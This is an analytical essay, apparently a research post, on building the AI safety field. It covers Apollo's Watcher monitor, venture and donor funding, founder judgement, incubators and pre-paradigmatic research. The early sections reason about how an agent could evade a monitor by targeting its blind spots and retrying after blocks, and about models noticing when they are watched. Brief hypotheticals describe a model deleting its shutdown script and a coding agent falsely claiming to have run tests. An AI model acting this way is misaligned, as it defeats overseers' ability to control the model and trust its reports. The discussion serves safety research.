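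The sale proves much less about alignment. To measure Watcher's accuracy, Apollo's researchers inserted failures of a chosen severity into records of real coding sessions, which gave them 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. Watcher caught 92.9% of the failures they rated 8 or higher out of 10, and all the ones it missed were rated 8. On Apollo's scale, that level includes some large but uncertain losses, as well as agents that are plausibly deceptive, evasive or weakening people's future control over them. Apollo doesn't break these misses down further, though level 8 is where an alignment researcher would most want a breakdown.

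These are also failures that researchers planted. An agent trying to evade the monitor would choose its own, and unlike a careless agent, it could choose them to suit the monitor's blind spots. Persistence would help it even if it didn't know where those were. If each severe action had a 7.1% chance of getting through, and the agent could try again after every block, ten independent attempts would give it a 52% chance of at least one success. A customer who investigated every block would stop the agent after the first block. But a company whose agents take a million actions a month might see hundreds of blocks, nearly all for honest mistakes, and stop looking closely.

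Watcher relies on language models for its judgements, so Apollo expects it to improve as they do, but the agents it monitors will improve too. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, the company predicted that misalignment would become harder to detect, mainly because models will better understand when someone is watching them. It also wrote that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. A customer who renews every year has no evidence on either point.

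The buyer can narrow the gap a little by telling a current model to get past the monitor and seeing whether it succeeds, much as a data centre owner can hire people to attack a secure box. Researchers in AI control run tests like this. The tests provide information about models that people can already use, and a customer who paid for such tests would be buying something closer to alignment research.

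Hobbhahn's requirement about customers looks only half met here. Apollo distinguishes damage to data and systems from signs that an agent no longer follows its user's intentions. Most failures today involve damage, so customers will mainly complain about that, and the company will mainly get better at preventing it. Apollo expects departures from users' intentions to dominate as agents work for longer without supervision. If Apollo is right, customers' interests will move closer to those of alignment researchers, perhaps in time for the feedback to matter.

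The product may also help research in another way. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that monitors at many companies could collect realistic, reproducible examples of misaligned behaviour, which researchers badly need. But the examples may contain customers' private code. Apollo has separate research and product teams for monitoring, uses what it learns from customers to improve its monitors, and says it will publish its findings so that AI developers, who are also potential competitors, can improve theirs. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes a test of auto mode, Anthropic's system for deciding whether its coding agents may take their next action.

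The same commenter worried that a "safety monitor" might really make AI reliable enough for businesses to use more of it, which would make more powerful models more profitable to build. Someone at Apollo replied that good monitors probably would make commercial AI more useful, but would hardly speed up development of the most advanced models, since the developers already have hundreds of people working on that full-time. The reply is reasonable about research but less convincing about revenue, because developers earn more whenever businesses run more agents.

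### Venture capital and donations

A safety company can also raise money from people who would never give to a research group. BlueDot's article put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. That may be low, since AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* lists $211 billion, a figure from the data company Crunchbase. The article also mentions Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab that raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers spend in a year. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research was a fifth the size of that round.

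A safety company can hope to raise far less than these totals suggest. According to KPMG's *Venture Pulse*, five American companies received $188.6 billion of the $330.9 billion that venture investors spent worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI alone received $122 billion. Apollo's first round is a better guide. Apollo Research (2026) named ten investors and reported more demand than it had room for, but it described those investors as people who understand and support its mission, which is a much smaller group than AI investors as a whole.

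The argument that companies can raise money faster is stronger. Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide such sums faster than donors. Luthien, a non-profit that joined Seldon Lab's second batch, gave slow grant cycles as one reason for becoming a public benefit corporation, though Seldon Lab also required a for-profit structure.

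BlueDot's article also claims that an AI safety non-profit relies on a few donors and suffers when one changes its mind, whereas a company with a strong business case can go to another investor. There are certainly more investors to try. KPMG (2026) counted 727 new venture funds in the first half of 2026, although 19 of them held more than half of the money.

But having many investors doesn't protect a company if they all lose interest at once, which a fall in AI shares could cause. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The chip companies in the PHLX index lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Prices fell again on 4 December.

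Venture investment did not collapse with them. Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026) attributed Europe's rise mainly to one $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, while the number of deals fell. Israeli startups raised a little over $900 million in November, below the year's monthly average of $1.16 billion, according to Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026). AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed 27 American rounds worth $4 billion in the week to 14 November, 23 worth $1.1 billion the following week, and 30 worth $9.5 billion in the week to 5 December. The totals vary widely because of a few very large rounds. The number of deals matters more to a small company, and in America it varied much less.

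Investors were also still putting money into venture funds. *Jensen Huang Resigns From Nvidia, Anthropic Eyes $1.4T IPO* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Norwest closed a $4 billion fund in the same week that Nvidia's shares fell nearly 12% in early trading after its chief executive resigned. However, investors often agree to a round weeks before the company announces it, so many of the deals in these figures probably predate the fall.

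Venture funding looks unsteady over the longer stretch of 2026. Worldwide investment fell from $332.9 billion in the first quarter, slightly more than KPMG's original count, to $227.4 billion in the second, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). It fell again to $170.9 billion in the third, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), so it had almost halved before November. Giant rounds account for much of the decline. The first quarter comes to about $144 billion without its five largest American recipients, and the second to about $122 billion without its ten largest deals, so ordinary startups faced a much milder decline than the totals suggest.

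Donations may be no safer than venture funding from a fall in AI shares. Much of the new money that alignment groups hope for would come from people who own stock in AI companies, above all Anthropic. Anthropic's listing succeeded two weeks after the worst day, so investors were still willing to buy. If the shares later lost half their value, their owners would have half as much to give, just as venture funds were becoming more cautious. A donor who already holds cash can keep giving through a slump, but a startup that spends more than it earns has to find new investors when its money runs out, even if that happens during a slump. Many of the safety companies that raised their first money in 2026 will reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

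## The case that founders need judgement the market cannot supply

Some experienced people in the field think the comparison with startups fails when a founder has to decide what to work on. Habryka made this argument in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. He wants many more people to start organisations, but he found Kidd's reasons weak, because people in alignment "don't have the forces of the market on our side". A startup founder can rely on customers for much of the needed judgement, whereas an alignment founder has to understand the problem well enough to choose a direction and have their own way to check progress. Habryka expects most young founders without both to end up selling AI companies training environments only vaguely connected to safety.

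### Choosing a direction without customers

Founders who understand their field are useful anywhere, but Habryka thinks they are much more valuable in alignment than at Y Combinator.

A simple calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose a founder picks a good direction 30% of the time, and customers expose a bad choice within eight months. The founder then gets six tries in four years, and has an 88% chance of picking at least one good direction. A founder who picks well 60% of the time is almost certain to find one. If there are no customers, and both founders spend the whole four years on their first choice, their chances are 30% and 60%. The better founder's advantage is therefore about 11 percentage points with customers and 30 without them.

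The answer changes if the problem is extremely hard. If the weaker founder is right 2% of the time and the better one 4%, judgement adds about ten percentage points with a market and only two without. A field in that position needs many attempts, as Kidd recommends, whoever makes them. So Habryka's argument works best if a good understanding of alignment gives a founder a decent chance of being right. He is not very confident of this. He thinks the best organisations had founders who wrote a lot and developed a good picture of the problem as they went along, but that even this doesn't predict success very well.

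Checking progress without customers takes research judgement, as a hypothetical example shows. Three recent graduates build a detector that reads patterns inside a language model to catch its lies. They tell the model to lie in half of its answers to a quiz, and the detector catches 96% of the lies. A donor renews their grant, an AI company invites them to give a talk, and two other groups start using the detector. Someone with years of experience in such methods would suspect that the detector had only learned to recognise the instruction to lie. They would try it on lies nobody had asked for, such as a coding agent's claim to have run tests that it skipped, and find that it did little better than guessing. The graduates could have done this in an afternoon, but they didn't think of it, and the people who funded or praised their work had no reason to insist on it.

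Habryka told Chen that when LessWrong changes how posts become visible, he can see the effect on readers within weeks, while a researcher may publish a report only every six months to two years. He also thinks many researchers mistake a higher score on an alignment benchmark for progress on alignment. But his own fast feedback covers only part of what he asks of research founders, because readership measures only whether research reaches people, and a wrong result can still reach many.

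He would like founders to show their judgement by writing in public, or by working for a substantial period under a mentor who has done so. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on other people, but didn't think they had to publish original research or post on forums to do it. Another commenter asked how anyone recognises good strategic judgement. Public writing helps a little, since critics can attack the reasoning before anyone spends money on it, though they may share the writer's mistakes.

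Nanda reached a similar conclusion by considering founders' daily work, in which they constantly have to judge what is best. A junior researcher can defer to a mentor on such questions, but a founder usually can't, and often gets no clear feedback from reality after a wrong answer. The likely result is a mediocre organisation, so Nanda generally recommends founding something only after gaining experience in the field.

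Choosing an established agenda doesn't remove the difficulty. Nanda thinks most attempts to start organisations in mechanistic interpretability are doomed, even though its basic methods are well known. Nanda sees field-building as somewhat safer, though it still takes strong connections and a sense of what will work.

### Donors, AI companies and prestige

A non-profit without customers still has people to please. Another commenter on Kidd's essay described a spectrum of founders. At one end are people who see themselves as founders and want to raise an army of researchers. At the other are researchers who reluctantly start a team because they see more work that needs doing than they can do themselves. The commenter expected the first group to drift towards whatever the AI developers and the largest donor wanted.

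The commenter argues that non-profits get their feedback mainly from donors, AI developers and their peers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The developers also strongly influence what those peers think. The commenter estimates that the developers employ most of the field's best people. Their safety work looks obviously important because it is close to the most advanced models, and ordinary machine-learning researchers admire those jobs too.

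A founder who wants to grow quickly also needs a very large donor, which at the end of 2025 mostly meant Coefficient Giving. The commenter thought its dominant outlook was close to Anthropic's, and recalled that until recently senior staff said working at an AI company was often the best strategic choice.

Funding can change a founder's research priorities without anyone being dishonest. If a founder proposes two projects and gets money for the one an AI company would find useful, the next proposal will probably resemble that one. After a few rounds, the founder may believe that this was the more important problem all along.

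The commenter named no group that had drifted in this way. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* comes closer to giving an example. It accuses groups that test AI models, such as Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, of consistently avoiding any mention of extinction, and argues that this makes them ideal for some of the employees and funders who worry about extinction. But a group may choose mild words to keep its access to companies and governments and still run the right tests. The paper would support the commenter's argument much better if it showed that the groups had changed what they test.

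The evidence is clearer that donors' preferences affect which organisations can operate. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* pointed out that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, had little interest in funding right-of-centre organisations. Other donors turned down most of the grants referred to them, so people had less reason to found such organisations.

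In a more recent case, Habryka told Chen, the Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped giving its quick early grants to advocacy groups. Habryka had helped build the fund's selection process. He said about 25 organisations had been expecting the money, and he guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He was planning a rival way of distributing grants, so he had a stake in this account. If it is right, those groups lost their early money because of a rule about the kind of work they did, regardless of how well they did it.

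Kidd liked the comment about the spectrum and accepted much of it. Kidd wrote that close connections between highly paid company staff and non-profit funders make it easy to concentrate too heavily on the most prominent agendas. MATS tries to prevent this by choosing some mentors for variety and putting people who disagree on its selection committee. It also requires people to declare conflicts of interest, including those involving romantic partners and frequent collaborators. Kidd expects the problem to shrink as the field grows.

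That depends on where the growth comes from. Chen had the impression that Anthropic employees who could already give planned to send most of their donations through one adviser, Longview. New donors who all follow the same adviser don't each add an independent opinion.

Habryka thinks Longview has mostly been limited to grants that look credible to its donors. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the conversation, who knows some of Longview's AI grantmakers, disagreed and said they were much less constrained by their leaders and donors than grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Longview doesn't publish its grants, so the question is hard to settle.

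The commenter on Kidd's essay also mentioned a harsher criticism, that MATS spends scarce donations on training staff for extremely rich companies. Kidd's figures weaken it, since most alumni who do safety work do it outside for-profit companies. The commenter was more hopeful about founders who are roughly 70% of the way to the research end of the spectrum, but doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract them. More podcast interviews and higher status for founders appeal most to people who already want to be founders.

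### Habryka's advice against incubators

If founders need judgement about their field, so do the people who advise them. In a 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka said he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the field they wanted to incubate. (Chen warns that an AI edited the published transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant, so the gist is more reliable than the wording.)

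One of his examples was a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The fellowship was meant to produce interesting ways of using AI to help people reason, but he thought the institute had done no such work itself. He had also seen research organisations that wanted to incubate good research without having produced any. He said Y Combinator's secret was that its founders had founded things themselves. He thinks people should consider starting an incubator only after they have started at least one organisation of the kind they want to help.

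Y Combinator supports only part of this rule. It shows that people who have started companies can be very good at helping others start them, but not that they need to know each company's field. According to Kidd, Y Combinator has funded several startups in AI security and interpretability, although its partners gained their experience in other fields. They can manage without that knowledge because a startup's customers will find out whether the product works. An alignment incubator has no customers to do this, so its staff need to understand the research as well as the founding. The lack of a market gives Habryka a good case for requiring research experience, independent of Y Combinator's example.

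Chen's incubator, Surplus, passed the test. Chen had already built Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Manifold, a prediction market, and Habryka considered both great infrastructure. Chen wanted the founders at Surplus to build similar infrastructure, such as tools that use AI to help people reason and work together, websites that spread the field's ideas, and a better grants process. Users can tell fairly soon whether most of these are any good, so Habryka's support for Surplus is weak evidence that an incubator can produce good alignment research.

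His support was also tentative. He was unsure what kind of founder Chen wanted. He was also unsure how the public websites would earn money, since AI 2027, a popular forecast he had helped publish, had made none. He thought Chen was not careful enough about people, and he worried that some of the founders would do harm.

Habryka admired Chen partly for a startup habit: he tried harder than almost anyone else Habryka talks to to get feedback quickly, fail fast and do painful things more often until they improve. Habryka is a great fan of Toyota's production methods and of the "lean startup", the practice of showing users a cheap early version and changing it in response. He called this the most successful tradition in history for creating organisations, and said that no other chief executive around him really understood it. He would like advice from Y Combinator's partners on how to hire quickly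 without ruining an organisation, or what to do when two employees are feuding. Most people he can ask are researchers, and he suspects that nearly everyone around him is improvising their management methods.

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that went through Y Combinator, also considered the community Y Combinator's strongest asset. It found the advice good but mostly available to the public. The community brought Andon Labs its second big customer, while the first had come largely through introductions from people in AI safety.

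Habryka even tells non-profits to find a customer. They can sell a product, charge for admission or clearly show somebody their impact. Chen gave the example of EA Global, a conference for people in the effective altruism movement, which learned something about what attending was worth when it began charging for tickets. This advice fits Habryka's reply to Kidd, because he objects to people starting organisations with neither a market to correct them nor enough understanding to correct themselves, not to startups in general. A conference can get most of its correction from the people who attend, but the three graduates with the lie detector cannot get theirs from the groups that use it.

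Habryka applies a weaker version of the rule to funders, because they affect an organisation's culture less than incubators do and can ask others for advice before deciding. Even so, he wouldn't become a funder in a field where he had done no good work. He also doubts that grantmaking should be anyone's only job, because full-time grantmakers stop experiencing the work they judge.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his conversation with Chen wrote that almost everyone who isn't a professional is bad at crucial parts of grantmaking. Manifund gives working experts a budget to distribute, and the commenter thought most of them chose grants substantially worse than ordinary professionals do. When Chen asked for details, the commenter apologised for a lazy criticism and said they were pleasantly surprised by the 2025 grants.

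Another grantmaker, who works on reproductive genetics, felt held back by a shortage of specialist information and analysis, not by a lack of other work. Habryka answered that he was talking about AI safety. He also refined his view, writing that first-time grantmakers are terrible and that the best have spent more than 100 hours on grants while also doing other difficult things, ideally including founding a successful organisation. He expected his own new funding process to include some professionals. This is more plausible than the original rule because it treats judging other people's work as a skill that also takes practice. But nobody in the discussion compared the results of the two groups' grants.

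### Learning by founding

Kidd's main answer to Nanda was that people learn to found organisations by doing it, just as they learn research. Kidd's example was Nanda, who had no significant experience of mentoring or field-building and had written relatively few papers when first asked to become a MATS mentor. Kidd now ranks Nanda among the field's most influential mentors and researchers, and would make the same bet again.

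The example shows that a short record can hide great ability. It is less useful as an argument about founders, because a new mentor at MATS works inside a programme run by others. MATS can stop inviting a mentor who turns out to be poor, but it is harder for anyone to remove the founder of an independent group.

Kidd also suggested that Nanda was unusually good, but not infallible, at predicting which interpretability organisations would fail. Kidd expected many small venture-funded startups to find good research directions, even if most of the startups failed. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* replied that safety ideas which venture investors will fund are very hard to find, and that founders would end up working on things that sound good to investors but do nothing for safety. Kidd answered "Maybe so!" and named Goodfire as a for-profit safety startup worth liking and Softmax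 as one that probably wasn't. To tell them apart, Kidd had to use the kind of judgement that Nanda and Habryka were asking for.

The two sides disagreed less about teams. Nanda was happy for people who know little about AI safety to start organisations with cofounders who know a lot, but struggled to think of any successful organisation without at least one highly experienced and competent cofounder. Kidd also likes to pair technical people with good operators, who can handle hiring, money and management. A field-builder in the discussion guessed that the field uses such pairs too little.

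Somebody then asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced when it started. Someone replied by naming Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, who joined shortly afterwards. Another commenter objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety and that they could see none on Akin's LinkedIn page, and the discussion ended there.

Apollo would be an important counterexample, since Kidd lists it among the field's central successes. But nobody said how much experience counts as "highly experienced". Kidd says Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, does a lot of research, so Apollo may show only that a capable researcher and a seasoned operator can succeed without a famous name.

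A list of successful organisations can't show whether experience helps founders succeed. If nine in ten had an experienced cofounder, that might be because experience helps, or because donors seldom fund anyone else. To find out, someone would have to count the failures too, and compare how often experienced and inexperienced founders succeeded with similar funding. Neither Nanda nor Kidd offered such a count.

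### Borrowing judgement from experts

A founder without research judgement could perhaps get it from a committee. MATS uses one to choose its mentors, but a commenter whom Kidd calls Jeremy thought the results were bad because MATS had dropped nearly all of its mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Jeremy worries more generally that people drift from the real problem to an easier one that doesn't matter, and that founders of new organisations are especially likely to do so.

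Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people who both did important research, and that MATS had made a tough decision after hearing from a committee of experts and from former trainees. Jeremy called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across, but did not accept the committee as an excuse. In Jeremy's view, the head of a programme should be able to defend its research choices on their merits. Jeremy added that Kidd and others at MATS were happy to do so, and simply disagreed with Jeremy.

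Habryka similarly thinks the biggest problem at MATS is that almost nobody on the staff is a great researcher or even attempts the kind of work they teach, which makes the programme hard to steer. Kidd pointed to rising scores on a coding test, better ratings from mentors and better job placements. Habryka replied that these mainly measure skill at machine learning, because that is what more and more of the mentors want. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly want this and considered it a good thing, since many of them believe that trainees can learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that they often can, but was gloomy about recruiting people who don't seem to care much about the risk of extinction.

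The argument about MATS shows the limits of relying on other people's judgement. Kidd can name the experts the programme consults, and its critics mostly accept that it is well managed, but they still disagree about whether it trains people for the right work. A different committee might have chosen differently. Somebody has to pick the committee, and Kidd admits that this choice introduces some bias.

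Experts disagree about whole organisations as well. Kidd was particularly excited by seven that Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, including Goodfire and Transluce. Habryka was much more pessimistic about all seven, and offered to bet on how they would look in five years, with a small trusted panel deciding the winner. Another commenter was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest.

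### Who should lead a research organisation

Kidd and the critics largely agree about research organisations. When a commenter insisted that founders must deeply understand their area, Kidd agreed completely and wrote that strong researchers should found research startups. Kidd also observed that leaders of large research non-profits such as RAND tend to have done research themselves, though usually not for most of their careers.

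The head of Redwood Research saw no reason to separate founders from researchers. A chief executive has to understand where the field is going, and in AI safety the product is often research. People don't find it odd that Elon Musk knows a lot about rockets. But this founder also admitted to doing more original intellectual work than was best for Redwood, and said some decisions were worse because the community rewards such work. An organisation whose leader would rather be doing research may hire slowly and neglect its staff.

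They still disagree about organisations that do other things, such as advocacy, training and product development. Kidd thinks founders of these organisations don't need research skills and can learn on the job, and that the bar "might be surprisingly low". But Kidd also believes the best field-building groups came from people who had already done field-building, which is close to Habryka's rule. A commenter thought advocates need a deep understanding too, because they have to know what they are arguing for and how the other side will answer.

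Habryka blames a lack of such understanding for serious mistakes in Coefficient Giving's support for community-building. Kidd replied that the funder had employed or worked with excellent researchers, such as Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, whose work had clearly informed its grants. Habryka later made a similar point about the funder's past, telling Chen that it had stayed on course because many of its staff spent part of their time on research and published their ideas. He thought it had since stopped working that way.

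All this suggests that an incubator that wants to produce research groups should choose a strong researcher first and then find an operator to help. A gifted operator without research judgement would have to rely on advisers for the most important decisions, and would have no good way of telling which advisers to believe.

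## The case for forming research agendas slowly

Habryka and Nanda ask who is ready to found a research organisation, but other researchers doubt that the field is ready for many organisations. They think alignment researchers still can't state their central problem properly, and that anyone who has to pitch a plan to donors or finish a project in twelve weeks will choose a question before knowing whether it is the right one.

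### Science before its first paradigm

The argument borrows an idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement so impressive that researchers adopt it as a model for later work. A paradigm gives them shared questions, instruments and standards for judging answers. This lets them do what Kuhn called normal science, which means measuring things more exactly and solving the puzzles the paradigm leaves open. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools start from different assumptions, authors keep rebuilding the subject from its foundations, and researchers struggle to tell which facts matter.

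One of Kuhn's examples is electricity, which had almost as many theories as leading experimenters in the early eighteenth century. Some thought attraction was fundamental and repulsion a side effect, while others considered the two equally basic. A third group thought electricity was a fluid, and in the 1740s several of them tried to collect it in a bottle. Their attempts led to the Leyden jar, the first device that could store a large charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory won followers largely because it explained the jar. Researchers could then stop arguing about first principles and study selected effects in detail.

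In 2026 AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory, described alignment as "pre-paradigmatic". Its organisers think present concepts of mind, values and purpose are too poor for anyone to state the core problems well. Researchers therefore borrow the language of other sciences to work on related problems, which they solve reliably. New ways of formalising the subject arrive slowly, and few try to cover all of it. In 2025 a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that everyone was "turning the same few cranks", even though the existing kinds of large project might be wrong or insufficient.

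When a field lacks a concept it needs, more data may not resolve a disagreement. In a hypothetical experiment, a language model deletes the script that would shut it down. One researcher concludes that the model wants to survive. Another concludes that it is imitating the many stories in which machines resist being switched off. They run the test 500 more times, and the model deletes the script 190 times, as both had expected. They disagree about what it would mean for a model to want something, so they can't agree on an experiment that would settle the matter.

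AFFINE told its participants not to do anything empirical, but Kuhn's history doesn't show that researchers should wait for better concepts before they experiment. The people who tried to bottle electricity were testing a crude idea, and Franklin's theory succeeded even though it couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn quoted Francis Bacon's remark that truth comes more readily from error than from confusion. The electrical researchers got out of their confusion because several schools each pushed their own idea hard, which supports variety more than a break from experiments.

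### Agendas with room for more people

Kidd thinks several research agendas already have room for many more people. Kidd's 2025 essay lists AI control, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, AI governance, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and the safety of models that anyone can download and modify. It even includes a theoretical agenda, the safety of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Hobbhahn's January 2026 list of fields ready for safety products and Coefficient Giving's large grant to Redwood Research reflect similar confidence.

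Work in some of these fields already looks like normal science. In AI control, for instance, a newcomer can learn within a few weeks to test a monitor against a model told to evade it, then try to raise the share of sabotage the monitor catches.

AFFINE's organisers wouldn't deny this, since they say researchers make good progress wherever they have formal tools. But they object that much of this work is about controlling weak or moderately strong systems, and they want people to work on superintelligence. Both sides can accept that the established agendas have room for more people, but they disagree about how much those agendas will achieve.

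One commenter on Kidd's essay thought it more than 50% likely that careful work with present methods will be enough. That work consists of training models to behave well, testing them for bad tendencies and monitoring them in use, until there are AI systems more competent than people and aligned enough to take over the research. Habryka sees hardly any progress of that kind. He thinks that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is about as likely to be safe when scaled up to superintelligence as anything Anthropic was building at the time, despite all of Anthropic's safety researchers. The founder model would suit the field fairly well if the commenter is right, because the field would mostly need people to carry out plans it already has. But a tenfold increase in such work would change little if Habryka is right. Neither proposed a test that could settle the disagreement.

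Training programmes have moved towards the established agendas. Kidd says MATS has become steadily better at producing "iterators", who improve methods through repeated experiments. The share of "connectors", who turn new theory into something others can test, seems to have fallen, although Kidd thinks their number has grown with the programme. A commenter on *Simon Lermen's Shortform* counted five mentors in the MATS "Agency" track and found that only two were trying to work out what agency is. As far as the commenter remembered, an early round of MATS had about six people working on roughly that question.

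### Why one way of seeing the problem may not be enough

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, made the main argument for variety. Shimi didn't expect any existing approach to solve the whole problem, but saw many of them as "productive mistakes", wrong or incomplete ideas that people could learn from and build on. Shimi also thought that important discoveries in hard areas of science tend to come from evidence gathered through many different approaches, and seldom from a lone genius who sees through the irrelevant details.

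One of Shimi's cases is nineteenth-century chemistry, as the philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in *Is Water H2O?*. Chemists knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. John Dalton assumed that a particle of water had one atom of each, so an oxygen atom had to be eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If the water particle had two hydrogen atoms instead, the oxygen atom had to be sixteen times as heavy. Careful weighing could not show which formula was right, because both predict the same weights.

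Other chemists measured gases by volume and found that two litres of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, which suggests two hydrogen atoms to one oxygen atom if equal volumes contain equal numbers of particles. But the result is two litres of steam, so each particle of oxygen would have to split in half, and many chemists thought that was impossible. Chemists also estimated the weights of atoms from how much heat different elements absorb. Each approach rested on an assumption that its critics could reasonably reject. Chemists settled on H2O only after comparing the results of several approaches, about half a century after Dalton published his theory.

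If all chemists had followed Dalton, they could have spent fifty years getting very good at weighing water without questioning his assumptions. Shimi worried that alignment was training its newcomers in roughly this way. Nearly every programme relied on established researchers as mentors, who pass on "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what kind of thing the problem is, along with useful skills. Newcomers then find it hard to explore a very different view of the problem. Shimi called this type of training an accelerated PhD and named MATS as an example.

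Refine therefore used a generalist mentor, Shimi, who tried to see the merits and faults of almost any approach. Shimi also rejected the common beliefs that a newcomer needs to know all the earlier literature, to have mastered mathematics and philosophy, and to have a background in machine learning.

Variety helped in chemistry because the rival schools all studied the same substances and could repeat each other's measurements. When results clashed, everyone knew that some assumption had to be wrong. Two conceptual theories of alignment may have no measurement in common, so they can coexist for years without either being used to correct the other. Shimi's argument is therefore strongest for new approaches that produce results people outside the new school can check.

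### What pitches and deadlines reward

Even a funder who wants unusual ideas may have trouble choosing them. Suppose two people apply to the same twelve-week programme. The first writes, "We will test whether three known methods catch sabotage by coding agents, and publish the results by April." The second writes, "I think we are confused about what it means for a system to have a goal, and I would like to work out why." The second project may matter much more, but the first applicant can describe a budget, a schedule and a result, while the second can't say what the result will be, or whether there will be one. A selector with twenty minutes for each application will nearly always choose the first. That will usually be the right choice, because most people with vague plans don't go on to make a discovery.

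AFFINE's organisers argue that donors and colleagues throughout the field reward work whose value they can easily see, and that most training programmes want such work within months. In an unsettled field, they argue, the only reliable way to produce it that quickly is to accept somebody's framing of the problem too early and do normal science within it. They think this leads some newcomers who could do useful work on the foundations to work on easier and less important problems instead.

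In the discussion of Kidd's essay, a MATS mentor described interning with the alignment researcher Owain Evans in 2017. The mentor basically sat around and thought about AI safety for three months. The internship led to some blog posts but nothing that would have impressed an employer. The mentor thinks it encouraged deeper thinking later on, though it is hard to say how much. A large majority of the projects at a recent MATS display looked shallow to this mentor. Few even seemed to be heading towards deep scientific work, though nobody expects such work to be complete in three months.

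The mentor said that trainees' careers benefit most from a project they can show people, even when mentors want careful thought. For the latest cohort, this mentor had chosen people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without feeling much pressure to produce anything, but didn't yet know how that would turn out. An applicant with no PhD or coding skills replied that such mentors had been incredibly hard to find. Most seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the applicant had felt unsure about applying at all.

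The internship is only one case, and someone whose internship had gone badly would be less likely to be mentoring at MATS and telling the story. Still, a programme that measures success by counting papers would have recorded it as a failure.

Trainees can feel pressure to show results even when a programme tries to remove it. MATS has repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on AI strategy, but attendance has been low. One commenter suspected that trainees stayed away because they were competing for money to extend their stay. Kidd replied that 75% of them had received the six-month extension in the latest round, so the pressure might not be that great. AFFINE's thirty participants faced no such competition, but they didn't believe the organisers' assurance that nobody would judge them on output, and they kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually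 told them to do ambitious theory and to avoid anything on which they could make real headway in a month.

A founder looking for an idea has the same difficulty. People usually neglect an important problem because they haven't noticed it, so a founder can't find it by asking them what they are neglecting. The commenter who complained about the same few cranks also warned against looking for ideas by circulating pitches.

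Kidd replied that criticism of pitches can reveal what the whole field is missing, and that many founders and funders have long lists of things they wish somebody would build. These lists probably contain good projects for a competent founder to start with, because they cover gaps that insiders know about but haven't had time to fill. They are much less likely to contain a new way of seeing the problem, since anyone who could list one would already have had the idea.

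### What happened when scientists got more time

Short grants can reduce a researcher's chance of finding a new idea that works. Suppose a researcher tries one new idea a year, and each has a one in ten chance of succeeding. With five years of secure funding, the chance of at least one success is 41%. If a donor reviews the work every year and drops anyone with nothing to show, the chance is only 10%, because nine in ten researchers lose their funding after the first attempt. A researcher who extends a familiar method can show something every year and keep the funding.

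In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints researchers for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds people rather than projects, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Researchers it doesn't renew get reduced funding for two more years. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research, pays for a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew it.

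Hughes picks outstanding scientists, so they are bound to look good in a simple comparison. The researchers therefore compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize-winners whose records made them likely candidates for Hughes. They also tracked changes in each person's output, so that someone who had always published a lot didn't count as a success for the programme.

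The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. Their topics also moved further from their earlier work. They had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before the appointment. These estimates imply that the share of their papers that flopped was about the same as expected, while the share that reached the top 1% was about 40% higher.

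This is good evidence that how funders treat failure affects what scientists attempt, though it doesn't isolate the effect of time. A Hughes appointment also brings money and prestige, and the prestige may attract citations. The selection committee may also have noticed promise that didn't show in a scientist's record of prizes and papers.

The lesson about incentives should apply fairly well to alignment. If anything, the time pressure in alignment is greater, since even the shorter grants in the study lasted for years, while MATS and Surplus run for ten and twelve weeks. But Hughes gave its freedom to scientists who already ran successful laboratories, so the study supports long appointments for researchers with a strong record and provides little evidence about newcomers.

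A biologist given five years of freedom still runs experiments, and these show that most bad ideas are wrong long before the review at the end. An alignment theorist could spend the same five years developing a mistaken framing, and a review committee that shared the mistake would renew the appointment.

### Venture capital in science

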